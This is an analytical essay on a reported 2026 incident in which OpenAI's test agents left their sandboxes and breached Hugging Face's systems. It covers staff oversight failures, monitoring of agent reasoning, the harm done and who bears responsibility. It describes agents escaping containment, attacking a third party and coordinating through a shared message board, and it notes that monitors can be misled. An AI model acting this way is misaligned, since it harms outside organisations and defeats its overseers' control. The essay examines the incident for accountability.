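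The on-call staff are most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. Their advice on 27 June looks bad in retrospect, but OpenAI does not explain what they could see or whether they had the authority to stop a run. Under its new rules, staff may end an experiment after a serious alert and are expected to pause it if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who can make such decisions. These changes suggest the old arrangements were unclear, which would shift much of the blame to whoever designed them.

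If OpenAI had kept the tests paused until somebody understood both the board and the internet access, this breach would almost certainly not have happened. The people who had seen the warnings only needed to tell those deciding whether to resume, which required no new technology.

OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded that system after studying this incident, so catching the same behaviour is an easier test than catching something new. Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as happened in Anthropic's test with Mythos 5.

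All of this evidence about the staff comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. Nobody has published an independent account of why the staff let the tests continue. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover their causes in training and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's investigators could examine neither in this case.

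### Who was harmed

Hugging Face bore most of the harm. Its staff worked around the clock to remove the agents, rebuild servers and replace credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a figure for the cost.

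OpenAI had turned off its filters for the attackers, but when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model it could run on its own computers.

Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before it knew who was behind it. In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect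 because the worm's creator released it deliberately, while no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to leave their sandboxes. The warnings in May and June would matter more under a rule like the one in Hawley and Murphy's bill, which depends partly on what a developer had reason to know.

### "OpenAI's agents did it"

This sentence identifies the right party. OpenAI controlled the model, the harness, the tasks, the message channel, the route to the internet and the decision to resume testing. JFrog, some of Hugging Face's users and Modal's customer also contributed, but listing them as OpenAI's equals would make responsibility look much more widely spread than it was. Hugging Face can ask OpenAI to pay without knowing which of 700 agents did what.

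The sentence is less useful for explaining the breach because it makes the agents sound like a single attacker, which is also how the attack looked from outside. The blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which still attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent". Only the messages showed how hundreds of separate runs had become a joint effort. A company that knew only that an agent had escaped might strengthen each sandbox but still leave the agents a shared place to write.

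It also leaves out the people who let the agents keep running. The agents' conduct does not explain why knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders handling the July incident. Whether OpenAI was careless depends heavily on that communication failure, and so far only OpenAI has published evidence about it.
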